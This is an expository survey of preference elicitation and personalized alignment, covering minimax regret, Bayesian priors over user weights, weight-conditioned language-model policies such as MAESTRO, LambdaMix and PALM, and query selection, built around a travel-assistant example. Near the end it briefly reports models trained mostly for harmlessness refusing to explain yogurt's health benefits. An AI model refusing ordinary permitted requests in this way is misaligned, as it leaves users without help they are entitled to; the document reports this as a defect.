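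As a useful check, they suggest working out the least favourable prior and asking whether it would be reasonable to act as if it were true. The travel assistant's prior fairly clearly fails this check because it assumes that every traveller cares about only one thing.

The equivalence can fail if the agent has to pick a single option instead of randomizing. With the cruise on the list, minimax regret then selects the car, which isn't the best choice under any prior.

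With only two options, the link between minimax regret and expected utility is simpler. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a planner who knows the average welfare under the current policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of people who vote for a new one. These two numbers put limits on the new policy's welfare but don't settle which policy is better. The midpoint of those limits is the average of the two numbers. Manski shows that a planner who uses minimax regret makes the same choice as one who maximizes expected utility and whose mean estimate of the new policy's welfare is that midpoint. If current welfare is 0.7 and 60% vote for change, the midpoint is 0.65, so both planners keep the current policy despite the majority vote.

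The flight and the express show why. The flight's advantage over the express is 9w − 5, which runs from −5 at w = 0 to 4 at w = 1. The maximum regret is 5 for the flight and 4 for the express, so an agent using minimax regret picks the express. At a mean w of 0.5, the flight's expected advantage is −0.5, the midpoint of that range, so an agent maximizing expected utility also picks the express. With more options the two rules can disagree, as they do once the cruise is on the full list.

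### Learning a prior from earlier users

Doctors had often used one set of utilities for everybody, which led to the advice that all women over 35 should have prenatal tests. Chajewska and colleagues instead fitted a normal distribution to the utilities of 51 pregnant women, whose preferences an earlier study had recorded in detail. They used this distribution as their prior and updated it as each new woman answered questions. Their program stopped asking when the expected regret of its recommendation fell below a set limit.

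They built the prior from four-fifths of the women at a time and tested it on the rest. Although the model had 108 possible outcomes, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the worst was 0.28. A stricter limit raised the average number of questions to between 5.9 and 9 and cut the worst loss to 0.087. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the program treated every answer as correct.

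Researchers later applied the same idea to language models. A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The usual kind gives everyone the same scores, so it tends to average out real disagreements. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained a neural network to turn a few of a user's answers into a probability distribution over hidden preferences. A reward model then used those preferences to score responses. In one test, some simulated users preferred helpful responses and others preferred honest ones, and the researchers kept only cases where the two groups disagreed. With GPT-2, a small language model, the method predicted about 75% of choices correctly, while a shared reward model got 50%, no better than guessing.

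In 2025 two groups returned to linear utility, assuming that each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few base reward functions. They learned those functions from many users' choices instead of naming the objectives in advance, so only the weights are unknown for a new user.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, estimated a person's weights from 10 to 20 answers. They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. They used the first 15 comparisons to estimate the weights. In the other 15, the volunteers chose the personalized response over GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The result is more impressive because the base functions came from simulated users, but 28 people is a small sample.

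In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) predicted new users' choices much better than a shared model did, using about 4 to 50 answers from each new user, depending on the dataset. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) tested LoRe again in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* and found much less benefit. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each model predicted correctly.

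| Data | Answers per new user in the original test | Shared model and LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Shared model and LoRe, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very diverse preferences | 9 | 86.4 and 93.3 | 90.5 and 88.6 |
| Paid workers comparing summaries | 50 | 60.0 and 66.2 | 59.0 and 61.0 |
| People from 75 countries rating chatbots | about 4 | 61.0 and 71.0 | 60.2 and 59.7 |

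Shenfeld and colleagues' method did worse still on the simulated users in the new test. It predicted 94.4% of choices for users it had trained on but only 81.1% for new ones. The two groups started from different language models, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, personalization based on a few answers can evidently do worse than no personalization.

Lee and colleagues blame the way both methods estimate weights: they fit each new user separately and keep a single estimate. A single estimate would be enough if it were the mean, since the choice depends only on the mean, but the weights that best fit a handful of answers can be far from it. If a traveller says they prefer the flight to the sleeper, the value of w that makes this answer most likely under the Bradley–Terry model is 1, while the posterior mean from a uniform prior is 0.74. LoRe uses the best-fitting weights. Shenfeld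 and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which works like a prior centred on zero rather than on the typical user. Both methods therefore use earlier users' data to learn what people care about, but not how much they usually care about it.

Lee and colleagues' own method keeps a distribution for each user and pulls it towards patterns common among earlier users. It predicted 95.1% of the new simulated users' choices. On the chatbot ratings from real people, its accuracy was 61.6%, only 1.4 points better than the shared model. Its lead over the best competing method on those ratings was largest when it had just one answer from the user, which is when a good prior should help most.

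### When the prior or the noise model is wrong

A prior that suits most people can work against someone unusual. Suppose the assistant's prior comes from earlier travellers, 95% of whom had a w of 0.2 and 5% a w of 0.8. A new traveller with a w of 0.8 says they prefer the flight to the sleeper. If the error rate is 10%, 45 of every 1,000 travellers would give this answer because it is true and 95 would give it by mistake. The mean of w therefore rises only to 0.39, so the assistant still books the sleeper, and the traveller loses 4.8. A second, independent answer favouring the flight would raise the mean to 0.69 and switch the booking, whereas one answer was enough with a uniform prior.

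The assistant's first decision was right for most people who give that answer, but wrong for this traveller. More answers can correct the error only if the prior gives the traveller's true weights some probability, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

The published tests tell us little about such people, because Bose et al. and Lee et al. both tested on new users from the same populations they trained on. A person may also care about something that no base function measures, as when a traveller wants to keep carbon emissions low. In that case, extra answers only help the agent find the least bad weights on the wrong objectives.

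Poddar and colleagues tested how their model handles answers that are noisier than expected by training it on accurate answers and then reversing some of the answers it received from test users. It still beat the shared model with 25% of the answers reversed, and longer sets of answers made it more robust. At 50% the answers carried no information, and its accuracy fell to that of the shared model, which is about as well as a method could do. However, random reversals are the easy case, because they tend to cancel out.

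A traveller who misunderstands the scores will make the same mistake each time. If they wrongly say twice that they prefer the flight to the sleeper, an assistant that treats the two answers as independent will put the probability that w is above 0.5 at almost 99%. Asking more questions of the same kind would only raise that probability.

People also change their minds. Boutilier's model assumes that a person's utility never changes, so an old answer counts as much as a new one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) lists shifting preferences, noise and the cost of collecting answers among the drawbacks of estimating weights for each user. A traveller who chose the cheapest fares as a student may want speed once they travel for work, and an assistant with years of their old answers would be slow to adjust.

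## Training one policy for every weight setting

An agent's estimate of a person's weights may change with every answer, and an agent with many users has to handle many sets of weights. Training a new policy for each set would be slow and expensive. A weight-conditioned policy takes the weights as an input, so the agent can keep using the same policy when the weights change.

### How the training works

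Training repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. Draw a set of weights at random.
2. Show the weights to the model, together with a task.
3. Let the model act, and score the result on each objective.
4. Reward the model with the weighted sum of those scores, using the weights from step 1, and adjust it so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

Suppose the travel assistant draws w = 0.8. Booking the flight then earns a reward of 8 and booking the sleeper earns 3.2. If it draws w = 0.1, the flight earns 1 and the sleeper 7.4. After enough rounds, the assistant should book the best option for whichever w it receives.

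Training therefore maximizes an average over w, as the Bayesian approach does, but this policy receives w before it acts. A Bayesian agent that doesn't know w has to make one choice for all its possible values. If every w is equally likely, a perfectly trained assistant scores about 7.03 on average, and one that always books the express scores 5.5. The trained assistant gets the extra 1.5 points or so only if the w it receives is correct.

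### From separate models to a single one

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning were giving policies the weights as an input long before language models could follow instructions. *Which Preferences to Train On?* traces the idea to at least 2011. Some researchers in the field still prefer to train a population of separate policies, because conditioning one policy on the weights works less well as the number of objectives grows.

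With language models, the simplest method was to train one model per weight setting, so eleven settings took eleven training runs. Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one model per objective. For someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it averages the parameters of the two models in those proportions. Averaging takes little compute, but nobody has trained the blended model itself. If one model always books the flight and the other always books the sleeper, a blend of the two is not guaranteed to find the express.

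Rewards-in-Context (Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains a single model whose prompt states a target score for each objective. The model learns by imitating examples that reached such scores. The designers have to know the range of each score in advance. Conditional Language Policy (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the four steps above. It gives the model a set of weights, either through the prompt or by mixing several sets of parameters, and rewards the model with the matching weighted sum.

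### How the weights reach the model

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) presents MAESTRO, which puts the weights in the prompt as percentages, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by short descriptions of the objectives. Without the descriptions, the model covered less of the range near the extremes. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the weights in the prompt, but writes each one as a number after a special marker. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small network to turn the weights into a list of numbers, which it adds to the model's internal state just before the model picks the next word.

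Another approach is to let the weights change the model's parameters. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, keep the original model fixed and train one adapter, a small set of extra parameters, per objective. With two objectives, and leaving out a constant, the model's parameters are

original + w₁ × adapter 1 + w₂ × adapter 2

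This resembles rewarded soups, but the adapters learn together under many different mixtures, so the intermediate settings get training of their own.

Karouzos and Aletras compared their method, LambdaMix, with a model that received the weights in its prompt. Both models started from the language model Qwen3.5-9B and trained on 32,000 responses. The researchers moved the weight from harmlessness to helpfulness in ten equal steps. With LambdaMix, the average helpfulness score varied by 1.93 points and the harmlessness score by 1.98. With the prompt, they varied by only 0.30 and 0.38. They also tested a larger model with LambdaMix on maths problems with instructions about format or length. As the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1, correct answers rose from 47% to 95% and compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%.

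They also tested what happens when the weights the model receives don't match the ones in its reward. The range of helpfulness scores shrank from 1.93 to 0.12 when they varied the mixture of adapters but always rewarded both objectives equally. It was 0.14 when they varied the reward but kept the mixture fixed during training. This makes sense, because training doesn't teach a model to respond to an input that doesn't affect its reward.

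It's less clear that adapters are better than prompts in general. MAESTRO changed its model's answers substantially through the prompt alone. When a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun, the model listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about laws and licences at equal weights, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. The two groups used different language models and training methods, and neither tested the other's method.

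Karouzos and Aletras also report that LambdaMix, at equal weights, did better on both scores than models trained only for equal weights. A model trained for one setting should do at least as well as a shared one if it trains for long enough, so the result probably means that the specialized models had not finished learning, not that sharing improves the best achievable behaviour.

### Which weights to train on

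A model uses mostly the same parameters for every w, so improving its behaviour at one w can make it worse at another. If it could learn its behaviour at each w separately, how often each w came up in training wouldn't matter, as long as all of them did. Suppose a change to the model raises the score by one point for 90% of the weight settings sampled in training and lowers it by one point for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so training favours the change, even though it leaves some users worse off.

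Designers usually draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Its parameters, α₁ to αₘ, one per objective, control where the draws concentrate. With two objectives, setting both parameters to 1 makes every w equally likely. Setting both to 5 makes most draws fall near 0.5, and setting both to 0.5 makes values near 0 and 1 more common. The MAESTRO researchers trained models with each of these three settings. Concentrating the draws near 0.5 worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, so a distribution tuned on one pair would have been a poor choice for the other.

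MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training. It looks for the policy that solves

max over policies of min over α of E[utility]

where E averages over weights drawn from the Dirichlet distribution with parameters α. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The program draws eight prompts with weights from the current distribution. The model answers them, and reward models score each answer against the others in the batch.
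2. The program multiplies each αᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ), where gᵢ estimates how much the average score would rise if αᵢ rose, and η sets the size of the step. This moves the distribution towards weights at which the model does badly.
3. The program draws 64 new prompts with weights from the updated distribution and trains the model on the matching weighted sums.

If the program instead trained only on the worst w in each round, the model would learn about one setting at a time, and that setting might jump from one round to the next. Limits on α keep the draws spread out.

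The researchers tested MAESTRO with the language model Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails, a collection of mostly harmful questions. The objectives were reward-model scores. The table gives the average utility over eleven weight settings and the utility at the worst setting. Bone Soups is a version of rewarded soups that trains models on mixtures of objectives and then averages the models. Panacea trains one model on objective weights drawn from a fixed distribution and feeds those weights in through the model's adapters.

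| Method | Harmless–helpful, average | Harmless–helpful, worst | Humour–helpful, average | Humour–helpful, worst | GPU hours (harmless–helpful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 9.0 |
| Bone Soups | 1.12 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 0.67 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 18.5 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 20.4 |

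Training eleven separate models took 102 GPU hours. MAESTRO's lead is larger at the worst setting than on average, which fits a method that trains on the worst cases. The adversary probably explains only part of the lead. On another set of questions, the researchers compared MAESTRO with a version that used fixed distributions instead of the adversary. The adversary helped a good deal when the objectives were humour and helpfulness, but only modestly when they were harmlessness and helpfulness.

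One weakness is that the adversary selects weights where utility is low rather than where regret is high. In the travel example, the best available option is worth 8 at w = 0 and 10 at w = 1, but only 5.43 at w = 3/7. An adversary like MAESTRO's would keep choosing values near 3/7 even after the assistant had learned to choose perfectly there. In the BeaverTails tests, the adversary concentrated on intermediate weights. The researchers take this as a sign of real conflict between the objectives, but the same pattern could appear even if the assistant had no room to improve at those weights. An adversary based on regret, like the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for mazes, would then choose other weights, but it would need a good estimate of the best achievable score at each w.

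MAESTRO also gains little when the objectives hardly conflict. In a test on summaries scored for quality and faithfulness to the original text, its average utility was 0.60, compared with 0.67 for Panacea and 0.65 for Bone Soups. When the researchers replaced the model that scored quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. If the fastest trip were also the most comfortable, w would not change which trip the travel assistant chose.

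### Why nearby weights can share a policy

Suppose the agent acts on weights w, but the person's true weights are v. Let x be the best option for w and y the best option for v. The person loses u(y, v) − u(x, v). Since x is the best option for w, the difference u(x, w) − u(y, w) can't be negative, and adding it gives an upper limit on the loss:

loss ≤ [u(y, v) − u(x, v)] + [u(x, w) − u(y, w)]

= (v₁ − w₁)(y₁ − x₁) + … + (vₘ − wₘ)(yₘ − xₘ)

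If D is the largest difference between the two options on any objective, then

loss ≤ (|v₁ − w₁| + … + |vₘ − wₘ|) × D

The sum in brackets is the distance between the two sets of weights, so the loss is at most that distance times the largest score difference.

If the travel assistant acts on a speed weight of 0.6 when the true weight is 0.4, it books the flight, which is worth 4 to this traveller. The sleeper is worth 5.6, so the traveller loses 1.6. Both weights are off by 0.2, so the distance is 0.4, and the two options differ by 8 points on each objective. The bound is therefore 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, twice the real loss. It's too high here because the derivation doesn't account for how much better the flight scores at 0.6. When the two options are tied at the weights the agent uses, the bound can be almost exact.

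The same argument works for policies if we replace the options' scores with the policies' average scores. Developers of language models usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Each policy's penalty appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out.

The bound also shows how precise an input needs to be. If the assistant rounds w to the nearest tenth, each weight is off by at most 0.05, so the traveller can't lose more than 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. In this example the actual loss never exceeds 0.15.

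### A small portfolio of policies

If nearby weights can share a policy, a few policies may be enough for everyone. With only the express on offer, a traveller could lose up to 4 compared with their best option. With the flight and the sleeper, the most anyone could lose is 0.5, at w = 0.5. With all three, nobody loses anything. The express is the best single option but isn't in the best pair, so an agent that starts with the express and adds a second option will miss the best pair.

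Kim and colleagues developed an algorithm called PALM that builds such portfolios of language models. It works in three stages.

**Grid.** PALM first lists weight settings so that every possible set of weights is close to one on the list. It takes one fixed step up from zero and percentage steps after that. Even steps of 0.1 might round the weights (0.95, 0.05) to (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the smaller one, and percentage steps alone would require infinitely many settings near zero. In one test, PALM used the levels 0, 0.2, 0.28 and so on up to 1, with each level after 0.2 at most 40% above the last. It gave each objective in turn a value of 1, paired that with every level for the other objective, and divided by the total so that the weights summed to 1. This gave 13 settings for two objectives.

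**Lazy search.** Training a policy for every setting would take a lot of computation, so PALM trains one only where it can't show that an existing policy is good enough. Suppose it has solved the travel example at w = 0 and w = 1, where the best utilities are 8 and 10. The best utility at any w in between can't lie above the straight line joining those two points, so at w = 0.5 it is at most 9. The flight and the sleeper are each worth only 5 there, so the shortfall could be as large as 4. PALM then solves w = 0.5 and finds the express, worth 5.5. The lines joining the three known points now limit the shortfall to 0.44 at every w, so PALM stops if the tolerance is 0.5.

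PALM then prunes unnecessary policies from the portfolio. With the same tolerance, it would drop the express, because at every weight setting either the flight or the sleeper is within half a point of the best option.

Kim and colleagues prove that, for d objectives, the portfolio never needs more than

d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d−1)

policies. Here μ sets the relative tolerance and α the absolute tolerance. The portfolio then contains a policy within a fraction 2μ of the best for every set of weights, plus an absolute error that shrinks with μ and α. This limit is very loose. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows about 560 policies for two objectives and 86 million for four.

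The portfolios in their experiments were far smaller. The table gives the largest percentage of utility lost under any tested set of weights, compared with using a policy made for those weights.

| Task | Objectives | Grid settings | Policies made | Policies kept | Largest loss, PALM | Largest loss, same number from an even grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, helpful maths answers | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
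| Safe, helpful answers | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpful, harmless, funny answers | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| General assistance (HelpSteer) | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

The comparison favours PALM somewhat, because PALM made at least twice as many policies as it kept, while the even grid made only the ones it used. When Kim and colleagues gave an even grid the same search and pruning, it still generally did worse. They tested between 20 and 200 sets of weights per task, so losses could be larger at weights they didn't test. The HelpSteer result is still impressive, since the search avoided more than 99.9% of the training runs that the full grid would have needed. The same portfolios did only moderately worse when scored on all 19 qualities measured by the HelpSteer reward model, many of which overlap.

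### Somebody still has to choose the weights

A weight-conditioned policy postpones the choice of weights until the policy is used. Even with a perfect response to every w, an assistant that doesn't know w still has to decide which response to use.

An agent with a posterior over w can give the policy the posterior mean as its weight input. If utility is linear, the policy then maximizes expected utility. Setting w can't always reproduce the minimax-regret choice, which can be the car, because no value of w would make a weight-conditioned policy choose the car.

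The weights could also come from the user's answers to comparisons, or from the request itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, argue that users struggle to set weights, for example when they ask for advice on a sensitive political topic and have to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They train a small network to predict suitable weights from each prompt. Its training data consist of responses that people preferred. For each one, the target weight on objective k is

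exp(rₖ/τ) / (exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(rₘ/τ))

where rₖ is the response's score on that objective and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score.

This can supply a sensible default, but it reflects what people tended to prefer for similar prompts. "Book me a trip to Vienna" doesn't show whether this traveller cares more about speed or comfort. The formula also assumes that a high score means a high weight, which isn't always true. Someone who chooses the express, with scores of 6 and 5, must have a w between 3/7 and 5/9 if their utility is linear. With τ = 1, the formula gives a w of 0.73, so the assistant would book the flight next time. The formula's w would fall within the traveller's range only if τ were above about 4.5. Xu and colleagues use the same formula only as a rough guide, and let their network adjust its predictions as the language model learns.

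He and colleagues suggest translating plain-language instructions into weights. That would be easier for users, but the translator would have to assign numbers to phrases like "fairly quick, but not too uncomfortable."

### When a stated weight gives the wrong behaviour

Even a user who is willing to state weights may not get the behavior they want. Kim and colleagues give the example of someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness and enters weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but the model doesn't behave as they intended.

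The travel example shows one reason. A traveller who asks for "60% speed, 40% comfort" may want a trip with a reasonable amount of both. At w = 0.6 the best option is the flight, which has no comfort. At w = 0.4 the best option is the sleeper, so a small change in the weights moves the speed score from 10 to 2. The weights describe how much an extra point of speed or comfort is worth, but people can easily read them as the mix the user will receive.

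He and colleagues found this problem in a simple game where an agent can catch fish or gather wood. When they trained agents on weighted sums, one of the two goals usually took over, regardless of the weights. Their method adds a penalty when the model's scores differ from the stated weights. If the travel scores ran from 0 to 1, this penalty alone would favour the express for the 60/40 request, because its scores of 0.6 and 0.5 are closest to the numbers the traveller gave. With this method, the game results closely followed the requested proportions. Language models trained this way on eleven weight settings also responded sensibly to new settings.

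But the penalty changes what the weights mean. If the traveller's w of 0.6 is a linear utility weight, the express is worth 5.6 to them and the flight 6, so taking the express loses them 0.4. A designer has to decide whether the weights users enter are trade-offs or targets, and tell users which.

A language model's responses can also change unevenly as the weights change. Kim and colleagues asked a model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. At one extreme the model answered that it depends on your perspective. At the other it answered no, and its response at equal weights was almost the same. But at weights of about 0.7 and 0.3, it answered that killing animals for fun is generally considered wrong. In one of Karouzos and Aletras's examples, about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 as the weight on harmlessness went from 1 to 0.5, then rose to 7.8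 when the weight reached 0. Averages over many prompts were much steadier. On the same model, average harmlessness never moved in the wrong direction between neighbouring settings, and average helpfulness did so once.

Sometimes an objective measures the wrong thing, and no choice of weights can fix that. When MAESTRO trained models on another set of questions with most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model for harmlessness gave such refusals high scores, while a different reward model penalized them.

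Kim and colleagues respond that a provider could build a small portfolio of preset policies, show users what each one does, and let them pick. A traveller can compare the flight, the express and the sleeper without knowing what w means. The guarantee on the portfolio also limits how much users lose by choosing from a short list, as long as they recognize the option that suits them. This seems the most practical approach for people who can't state their weights, though it is harder to use when a policy's effects appear only over many decisions.

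A menu also helps with safety, because a provider can test five presets much more thoroughly than a continuous range. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could lower the weight on harmlessness and get more harmful responses, so they recommend testing the available settings and restricting some of them.

### Trade-offs that weighted sums miss

The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. The car is on it, but no w makes the car the best choice, so an assistant trained on weighted sums will never learn to book it. The same happens wherever the front is non-convex, meaning it bends inwards and leaves some options below the straight line between their neighbours. *Which Preferences to Train On?* acknowledges that its guarantees don't cover these options.

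A person with linear utility loses nothing from this, and random mixtures can fill the gaps for someone who cares only about the average over many trips. A traveller who wants one trip that is reasonably fast and reasonably comfortable needs a different objective.

The penalty in He and colleagues' method can reach some of the missing options. For a target of half speed and half comfort, the car's scores of 0.52 and 0.52 are closer to the target than the express's 0.6 and 0.5, so the penalty alone would favour the car. But for someone with linear utility and a w of 0.5, the car would be worth 0.52 on these scores and the express 0.55.

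## Choosing which question to ask

An agent can reduce its uncertainty about a person's weights by asking them questions, called queries. In the travel example, asking "Flight or sleeper?" cuts minimax regret from 4 to 0.5, but asking "Express or car?" may leave it at 4. The agent therefore needs a rule for choosing questions and another for deciding when to stop.

### Kinds of question

The table gives four kinds of query, each with an answer the traveller might give.

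| Kind | Example | Answer | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on a value | Is a point of speed worth at least as much to you as a point of comfort? | Yes | w is at least 0.5 |
| Standard gamble | The flight for certain, or a 60% chance of a perfect trip and a 40% chance of an awful one? | Flight | w is at least 0.6 |
| Pairwise choice | Flight or sleeper? | Flight | w is at least 0.5 |
| Comparison of policies | The flight if there is a seat and otherwise the express, or always the sleeper? | The first | w is at least 0.49 |

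In the standard gamble, the perfect trip scores 10 on both objectives and the awful one scores 0 on both. The gamble is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to any traveller with linear utility, and the flight is worth 10w.

If the person says they prefer x to y, the feasible set keeps only the weights for which

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + wₘ(xₘ − yₘ) ≥ 0

With three objectives, the set of possible weights is a triangle, and each answer removes the part of it on one side of a straight line. An agent that keeps a probability distribution over the weights updates it with Bayes' rule instead, and if answers are sometimes wrong, it never rules out any weights completely.

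Zilberstein and colleagues also let people say that two outcomes are too close to call, which can be the most useful answer. If the traveller says this about the flight and the sleeper, and the margin of error is half a point, w must be between 0.47 and 0.53.

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries about rewards, such as whether the reward for an action in some state is at least b. They point out that an agent can restate such a query as a standard gamble, so that the person chooses between two options instead of judging a number. But the answer also depends on how the person feels about risk. A cautious traveller with a w of 0.4 might take the flight just to avoid the chance of an awful trip, and the agent would wrongly conclude that w is at least 0.6.

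Asking people to compare whole policies spares them from judging a situation's immediate reward alone, which is hard because people often call a situation good for what it leads to. However, Regan and Boutilier consider these comparisons mentally demanding and suggest describing a policy by how often it leads to the events that matter, such as a missed connection.

### Halving the largest gap

The simplest selection rule has three steps:

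1. For each unknown number, subtract its lowest possible value from its highest.
2. Pick the number with the largest gap.
3. Ask whether it is above or below the middle of its range.

The travel assistant has only one unknown number, w, which lies between 0 and 1. It should ask a question that divides this range at 0.5, so that either answer halves it. "Flight or sleeper?" is such a question.

This rule needs very little computation, but it ignores whether a number matters to the decision. An assistant might be very unsure how much a traveller values a hotel breakfast and ask about it even when every trip on the list is a day trip.

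### Asking about the current choice and its rival

Regan and Boutilier's second rule, the current solution strategy, uses the minimax regret calculation to decide what matters. That calculation produces a policy for the agent and a rival policy that would cause it the most regret. The rule then works as follows:

1. For each unknown reward, find how often each of the two policies would earn it, with later occasions discounted.
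2. Multiply the larger of these two frequencies by the gap between the reward's upper and lower limits.
3. Pick the reward with the highest result, and ask whether it is above or below the middle of its range.

Suppose one reward has a gap of 10 and a frequency of 0.1, and another has a gap of 4 and a frequency of 0.5. Multiplying gap by frequency gives 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so the agent asks about the second reward, although the first is more uncertain. If neither policy ever earns a reward, learning about that reward can't reduce the regret between them.

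With a short list of options, the agent can ask the person to compare its current choice with the rival. The travel assistant's minimax regret choice is the express, and its regret is greatest for a traveller who would have preferred the flight. The assistant would ask "Flight or express?", which splits the possible values of w at 5/9. If the traveller picks the flight, no regret remains. If the traveller picks the express, the assistant switches to the sleeper, whose maximum regret is then 0.89.

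Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A program answered the bound queries correctly, using a reward function hidden from the agent. With the current solution strategy, minimax regret reached zero in under 100 queries on average, or fewer than two per reward. The agent's policy was already close to the best after fewer than 50 queries, and the agent used the remaining queries to prove that.

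The current solution strategy did this while leaving most of the uncertainty in place. Regan and Boutilier added up the lengths of the ranges in which rewards could lie, and 67.8% of the original total remained at the end. The largest-gap rule left only 15.6%, yet regret fell more slowly. The current solution strategy asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones.

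They also tried a problem in which a controller divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. It had 900 reward parameters, and each answer would require a server to run a computationally intensive simulation. Minimax regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, and the strategy asked about only 12% of the parameters. When the agent instead used maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value, the same strategy asked about 68% of them. A maximin agent tends to ask about whatever could make its policy's value low, even if every other policy would do equally badly.

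*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to language and image models. The program generates a pool of responses to a user's request. It then repeatedly asks the user to compare the response that seems best so far with the one that could beat it by the most under any preferences that still fit the user's answers.

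The test of this method involved 960 people recruited online. Some played a described character and others followed their own tastes. After ten questions about food suggestions, people following their own tastes preferred the resulting response to the model's standard one 85.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% when the questions were about random pairs. For images, the figures after 20 questions were 82.4% and 79.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

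The program treats every answer as correct. A version that allowed for mistakes ruled out preferences more slowly and needed more questions. Assuming that answers are correct may be reasonable when a bad result means an unappealing dinner suggestion, but a mistaken answer could lead the program to rule out the right response.

Asking only about the current favourite can also go wrong. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may then settle on an option that is better than its close alternatives and miss a much better one elsewhere. Of the interactive methods it reviews, only two account for this risk, using a measure of their own uncertainty. The rest choose questions at random, show a varied selection, or always ask about the current favourite.

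### Expected value of information

The expected value of information is how much a query is expected to raise the utility of the decision that follows it. An agent with a posterior calculates it in four steps:

1. For each possible answer to the query, work out its probability.
2. Update the posterior as if the person had given that answer, and find the option that would then have the highest expected utility.
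3. Average these highest utilities, using the probabilities from step 1.
4. Subtract the expected utility of the best option without asking.

For a query q with possible answers a, this gives

EVOI(q) = Σ P(a | q) × max over x of E[u(x, w) | a] − max over x of E[u(x, w)]

where the sum runs over the answers. The agent asks the query with the highest value.

Suppose the travel assistant starts with a uniform prior over w. The express is then the best option, with an expected utility of 5.5. If the traveller picks the flight over the sleeper, the mean of w rises to 0.75 and the flight is worth 7.5. If they pick the sleeper, the mean falls to 0.25 and the sleeper is worth 6.5. Each answer has a probability of one half, so asking raises the expected utility from 5.5 to 7, and the question is worth 1.5.

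An assistant that knew w exactly would average 7.03, so perfect knowledge is worth only 1.53. One well-chosen question delivers 98% of that.

| Question | Divides w at | Minimax regret after the less helpful answer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight or sleeper? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Flight or express? | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.48 |
| Express or sleeper? | 0.43 | 1.14 | 1.46 |
| Express or car? | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.78 |

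A question has value only if at least one answer would change the decision. If the assistant couldn't ask, it would book the express. The best question doesn't mention the express, but either answer would make the assistant book something else.

Mistaken answers make a question less valuable. If the traveller's answers are right 90% of the time, the flight is worth only 7 after one answer and the sleeper is worth only 6.2 after the other. The average is 6.6, so the question is now worth 1.1. Asking it a second time would add only 0.09, even if mistakes in the two answers were independent.

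Wang and Boutilier use the same idea with minimax regret. They tried three ways to score a standard gamble query by how much it would reduce regret: the reduction from the less helpful answer, the plain average of the reductions from the two answers, and the average weighted by how likely each answer is. The weighted average requires a prior, but the agent uses that prior only to choose questions. It still makes its final decision by minimax regret, so a bad prior can lead it to ask extra questions but can't invalidate the guarantee.

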